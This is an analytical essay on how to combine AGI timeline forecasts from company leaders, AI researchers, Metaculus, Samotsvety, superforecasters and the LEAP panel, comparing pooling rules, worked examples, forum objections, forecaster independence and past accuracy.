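Todd cites no later forecast by the whole team. Eli Lifland, one of its leaders, has since published several with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. That scenario, from April 2025, has AI taking over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later, though readers often took the title as a prediction. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026),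 that the story's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The group's model had produced December 2028, and he moved the date later to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced that model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group also switched to a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

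Lifland's median for the automated coder was then early 2032. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2030, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. His main evidence came from METR, which measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, counted in human working time. Lifland now thought that this length was doubling every 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had previously assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. Lifland put a 10% chance on the milestone coming by June 2027 and a 10% chance on it coming after October 2070.

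Three months later the dates moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

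The biggest cause was a METR report that estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

If Todd's table included these authors, it would show at least a 25% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work by 2027. But their forecast depends heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In less than a year, Lifland had gone from forecasting an automated coder in early 2032 to forecasting a more capable system in 2027, so another surprise could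 change his forecast a lot again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists others who changed their forecasts after the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics.

### The same question for experts and superforecasters

All these comparisons mix different people, dates and definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions at the same time through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. It asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

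The forecast defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

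The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts, who gave a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability slightly sooner, by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

Asking about the panel's agreement lets the institute settle the question with a poll instead of deciding for itself whether AGI exists. But a similar earlier question had caused trouble. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched AI progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it had asked for a share of panelists.

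Critics on the EA Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Two panelists who expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure and the other is 99% sure. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote does not necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

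The 2026 question avoids this error because it is about the probability that a majority will agree. But it is still a forecast of opinion, and panelists might take years to recognise AGI, so the forecast dates could be later than the arrival of AGI itself. The remaining 20% covers both a century without AGI and one in which AGI arrives but the panel never agrees that it has.

On this question, the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters are only three years apart. In Todd's table, the researchers surveyed in 2023 and the superforecasters of 2022 differ by 15 years on the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving. Part of that 15-year gap may therefore come from the different dates and definitions.

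But experts and superforecasters can disagree even when they answer the same question. In the XPT, both groups gave dates for advanced AI in the same months of 2022, and the experts' median was 2046, 14 years before the superforecasters'. The two groups agreed more closely in 2026, most likely because superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have, although the two projects used different panels and questions. LEAP has some direct evidence of this shift. Its panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap.

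A large gap remains between LEAP and Metaculus, and differences in when the forecasts were made cannot explain it. In 2026 the Metaculus median was November 2030, while both LEAP groups forecast the late 2040s or 2050, even though LEAP leaves out physical work. LEAP's definition is otherwise much broader, since it covers every office occupation and Metaculus has only four tests. Metaculus may also attract people who expect a lot from AI, as Todd suspects. Measuring how much each of these matters would require asking LEAP and Metaculus forecasters the same question.

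## Combining the groups, and the objections

At the end of his review for 80,000 Hours, Todd puts "some weight on all the groups", but he does not say what the weights are or how he applies them. Readers therefore cannot retrace how he reached his judgement that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility. A pooling rule, a formula for combining several probabilities into one, shows how much that judgement depends on each group.

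### Three pooling rules

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take their arithmetic mean, as AI Impacts did for its survey of researchers. One confident forecaster can shift the mean a lot, and differences between very low probabilities barely affect it. In an example from Adamczewski, the mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%, although that forecaster now thinks the event is ten times less likely.

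The median is the middle answer, so extreme forecasts cannot distort it, but it works badly when opinion splits into two camps. If 51 people put a chance near zero and 50 put it near 100%, the median is near zero, but it would be near 100% if one person switched camps. The researchers split in roughly this way over whether AI could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100. With only five groups, the median is the view of whichever group is in the middle.

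The third rule is the geometric mean of odds:

1. Convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*).
2. Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of forecasts. Call the result *G*.
3. Convert back into a probability, *G* / (1 + *G*).

This rule gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight. In Adamczewski's example, the result is 3.2% for the first pair of forecasts and 1.0% for the second. The lower result is sensible if the person who said 0.1% is well informed, but misleading if they are overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

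Adamczewski could not apply the rule directly to the survey because many researchers' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in most years. He tried capping the extreme values before applying it, but the result depended heavily on the cap. It came close to the ordinary mean only when he treated forecasts below 10% as 10% and forecasts above 90% as 90%.

One can also pool dates instead of probabilities, but their mean can be badly misleading because a date can be arbitrarily late. When AI Impacts asked researchers how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000.

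### Two worked examples

Neither of these calculations is in Todd's review. They are illustrations of what "some weight" could mean.

The first way to combine the groups is to pool the 25% years in Todd's summary table, the years by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Their mean is 2032 and their median is 2029. Leaving out the company leaders moves the mean to about 2034. Leaving out the XPT superforecasters instead, whose date of 2047 is furthest from the others, moves it to 2028.5. Replacing the researchers' date with the later one from Adamczewski's reanalysis, about 2052, would move the mean to 2036 and leave the median at 2029.

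The second example pools the chance of AGI by 2030. It leaves out the company leaders, who gave no usable probability. The other four inputs are:

- 44% for Metaculus, on a straight line between its original 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031;
- 17.5% for the researchers, on a straight line between 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2031;
- 28% for Samotsvety, as Todd reports it;
- 1% for the XPT superforecasters, from the question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists.

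The mean probability is 22.6%. The four odds are 0.786, 0.212, 0.389 and 0.0101, and their product is about 0.00065. The fourth root of that product is 0.160, which is the geometric mean of the odds and corresponds to a probability of 13.8%.

The XPT figure causes most of the difference between the two results. It is also the hardest figure to justify including, because it comes from a question that defines AGI differently. On the question that Todd used, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035, so their chance by 2030 could be at most 5%.

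| Forecasts included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, with XPT at 1% | 22.6% | 22.8% | 13.8% |
| All four, with XPT at 5% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| Without XPT | 29.8% | 28.0% | 28.7% |

The choice of rule hardly matters unless the XPT is included. When it is, the difference between 1% and 5% changes the geometric mean of odds by almost six points, even though most people would call both "very unlikely".

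The order of the steps matters too. The average of the four groups' 25% years is about 2034, but averaging the probabilities first and carrying them forward gives a mean that reaches 25% in about 2031.

Todd's conclusion does not depend on a precise figure. If each of the four groups gets at least a tenth of the weight, the weighted mean must be between about 10% and 35%. A reader could call anything in that range a realistic possibility. But 10% and 35% might require quite different plans, and "some weight" is too vague to determine which is closer to the truth.

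### Objections from the EA Forum

When Todd posted his longer article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, to the EA Forum, several commenters objected to his use of expert opinion. The article opens with forecasts by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which one commenter called a weak opening because company heads compete for investment and so have an incentive to give early dates.

Todd replied that his article was about what AI will be able to do, whereas the tobacco example was about harm. He said it seems reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. He would neither defer to the leaders nor ignore them, and he thought they were most worth listening to about specific capabilities expected within two or three years. A commenter answered that carmakers also have reasons to exaggerate.

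Another commenter noticed that Amodei had said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still saying so in 2025. Todd thought the 2023 prediction was about a system that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, while the 2025 one was about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He conceded that Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past.

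Sarma and colleagues, in their report for RAND, treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms spend on AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast. But they point out that the firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims, so the spending does not independently confirm the claims. A firm may also spend heavily only because it fears that a competitor will build AGI first.

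Company revenue forecasts seemed to imply that AGI was not near. A commenter noted that OpenAI reportedly expected revenue of $100–120 billion in 2029, less than half of Microsoft's revenue at the time of the comment. Todd suggested that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher figure. The reply was a sharp question about whether OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI was near and lying when it implied the opposite. Todd said he did not especially trust the company on either point.

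The objection about incentives is a strong one against the leaders' dates, but it weakens the review only slightly, because leaving those dates out moves the average 25% year by less than two years.

A second objection was that Todd emphasizes experts who agree with him and discounts those who don't. He had said that he gave little weight to the researchers' forecasts because publishing AI research is a different skill from forecasting, yet he opened with three company leaders, who are not expert forecasters either. Todd answered that he was examining the companies' claims, not asking readers to believe them.

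That is a fair description of the longer article, which relies mainly on trends in computing power and algorithms. The review is more open to the charge. Todd lists weaknesses for every group, including company leaders' lack of forecasting expertise. But he expects the leaders to be wrong by "maybe only" a few years, while he gives several reasons to discount the two groups with the latest dates. Those reasons may all be good, but he doesn't state his weights, so readers can't check whether he applied the same standard to each group.

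Todd's critics can be selective too. A forum post titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that most AI experts and superforecasters give dates closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10. For researchers, that fits only the 2116 date for automating every occupation. In the same survey, their date for automating every task was 2047, 24 years after the survey. Todd's table uses only the answers about tasks.

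In the third objection, a commenter said people should stop citing Metaculus because nobody can make money there, and that they might as well survey an internet forum of enthusiasts.

Money would help less than this suggests. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on settled questions, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. On a question that may stay open for decades, a real-money market ties up each bettor's capital until the end. If few people trade, a wealthy participant with a stake in AI can also move the price. Another commenter in the thread, who offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, accepted that this would not suit anyone who expects doom or utopia soon after AGI, since winnings would then be worth little. Todd's own worry, that Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI, is harder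 to answer than the complaint about money.

### Are the groups independent?

Five groups that reach similar conclusions separately provide much stronger evidence than five that copy one another. Sarma and colleagues lean towards seeing the forecasts as independent. They write that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal".

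Yet they also say that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Todd's groups are linked in many ways. Lifland helps lead Samotsvety and co-wrote *AI 2027*, which Todd added to his review. Todd sits on the LEAP panel. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. Sarma and colleagues cite Todd's review as part of their evidence for the shift, so someone who cites both is partly counting the same evidence twice.

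The groups also watched the same events. ChatGPT came out between the researchers' 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the Metaculus date fell sharply over the same period. The individual forecasters that FutureSearch tracks also often changed their forecasts together. If ChatGPT was good evidence that AGI was closer, everyone should have shortened their timelines, but five groups reacting to it don't provide five independent pieces of evidence.

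If five groups are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then by a standard formula they are together as informative as 5 / (1 + 4*r*) independent groups. That is five groups if *r* is 0, but only 1.7 if *r* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *r* for these groups, and nobody can until there are many settled forecasts to compare.

Models based on computing power are partly independent of opinion because they start from measured quantities, such as the growth in spending on chips. But they also need guesses about how much computing power AGI requires, and those guesses vary enormously. All five of Todd's groups supply opinions, so his bottom-up argument about what drives progress is a more useful check on the survey of experts than a sixth group of forecasters would be.

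Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging forecasts as if each were an independent data point. They suggest sorting people by how they think AI progress works:

- "Scaling maximalists" think that current methods with more computing power will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- "Paradigm shift advocates" think that new ideas are needed as well. Some expect those ideas to bring AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others expect it to take until the 2050s or later.
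- "Economic skeptics" may expect AGI soon, but think that it will take until the 2040s or later to transform the economy.

This avoids a problem with averages. If current methods are enough, AGI might arrive around 2030, and if not, it might take until the 2050s. The average is about 2040, which neither side considers likely. Todd's bottom-up forecast has a similar shape, with the highest chance of AGI in the next few years and a lower chance in each year after that.

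Sorting does not remove the need for weights, however. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for early AGI still needs some idea of how likely the scaling maximalists are to be right.

### Can past accuracy set the weights?

The obvious way to weight the groups is by their past accuracy. Since AGI has not arrived, they can be scored only on related forecasts, and the older record is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that expert forecasts closely resembled both non-expert forecasts and past forecasts that had failed.

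Better evidence comes from the XPT, as 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group gave to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
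| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. These results give Todd a better reason to discount the XPT forecast than his undocumented claim about computing power.

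How far this should shift the weights depends partly on whether the four results count as independent tests. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same surge in AI's ability to read and reason, and counted as a single test, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. Across all the settled questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. These experts were also tournament participants, so their record does not necessarily apply to the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

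Even a large change in weight would have a modest effect. In the second worked example, halving the weight of the XPT superforecasters raises the mean from 22.6% to 25.7%.

The tournament also offers some support for pooling forecasts. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on existential risk by 2100. Those views are different from AGI dates, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best short-range forecasters share a particular view of the long run.

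The LEAP experts' forecast for hard programming problems, which GPT-5.2 soon beat, supports the same conclusion as the XPT results, but the test was small. According to a reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's article, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems.

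These tests compare experts with superforecasters. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that comes closer to comparing people who have short timelines with people who have long ones. In it, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast measures of AI progress through 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, almost exactly the actual score of 40.7%. The median forecast was too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks, at 62% against an actual 82%, and a little too high for a set of software problems. The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion. The median forecaster had expected $16 billion.

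People who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, the survey provides little evidence about people who think it is fifty years away.

Such scores also may not settle the argument because two people can agree about next year's test results and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree crucially about how well test results track progress towards human-level AI, so both could forecast those results perfectly for years without learning which of them is right about AGI.

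The case for giving Samotsvety's forecasts extra weight relies partly on guesswork. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives two reasons to prefer them to the XPT superforecasters' forecasts, and labels both as guesses: Samotsvety's members have probably spent longer thinking about AI and probably know more about the technology. Both are plausible, and the XPT results suggest that knowledge of the subject did help with AI questions.

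### The aeroplane analogy

Todd argues for acting despite this disagreement with an analogy to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. He writes that a passenger should act as if there were a significant risk, rather than treat the lack of consensus as a reason to do nothing.

Todd is right about the aeroplane, but the 30% is the share of experts who expect an explosion, not the probability of one. Suppose an expert "expects" an explosion if they think it more likely than not. The average probability is then about 15% if the 30% are barely convinced and everyone else is certain that the plane is safe, but about 64% if the 30% are certain it will explode and everyone else puts the chance just below half.

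The confusion can also make a risk look too small. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* says that most AI experts doubt that scaling up language models could lead to AGI, but an expert can doubt this and still give it a 10% or 20% chance.

In the aeroplane example, the passenger doesn't need a pooling rule to decide whether to board. They should refuse if the harm of dying, multiplied by the chance of an explosion, is greater than the harm of missing the flight. If dying is at least 10,000 times worse than missing a flight, they should refuse at any chance above 0.01%. Every way of reading the experts' vote gives a much higher chance.

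The aeroplane comparison fits AGI when preparing takes little money or effort and being unprepared could be disastrous. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But people can't avoid AGI the way a passenger can avoid a plane by taking a later flight, and some preparations take a lot of either money or effort, or would be wasted if AGI came in 2050. A student can reasonably take a course on AI whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 14% or 30%. Someone thinking of abandoning a medical degree because of AGI might decide differently at those two figures. Both figures come from the same four groups, depending on the pooling rule and whether the XPT is included.
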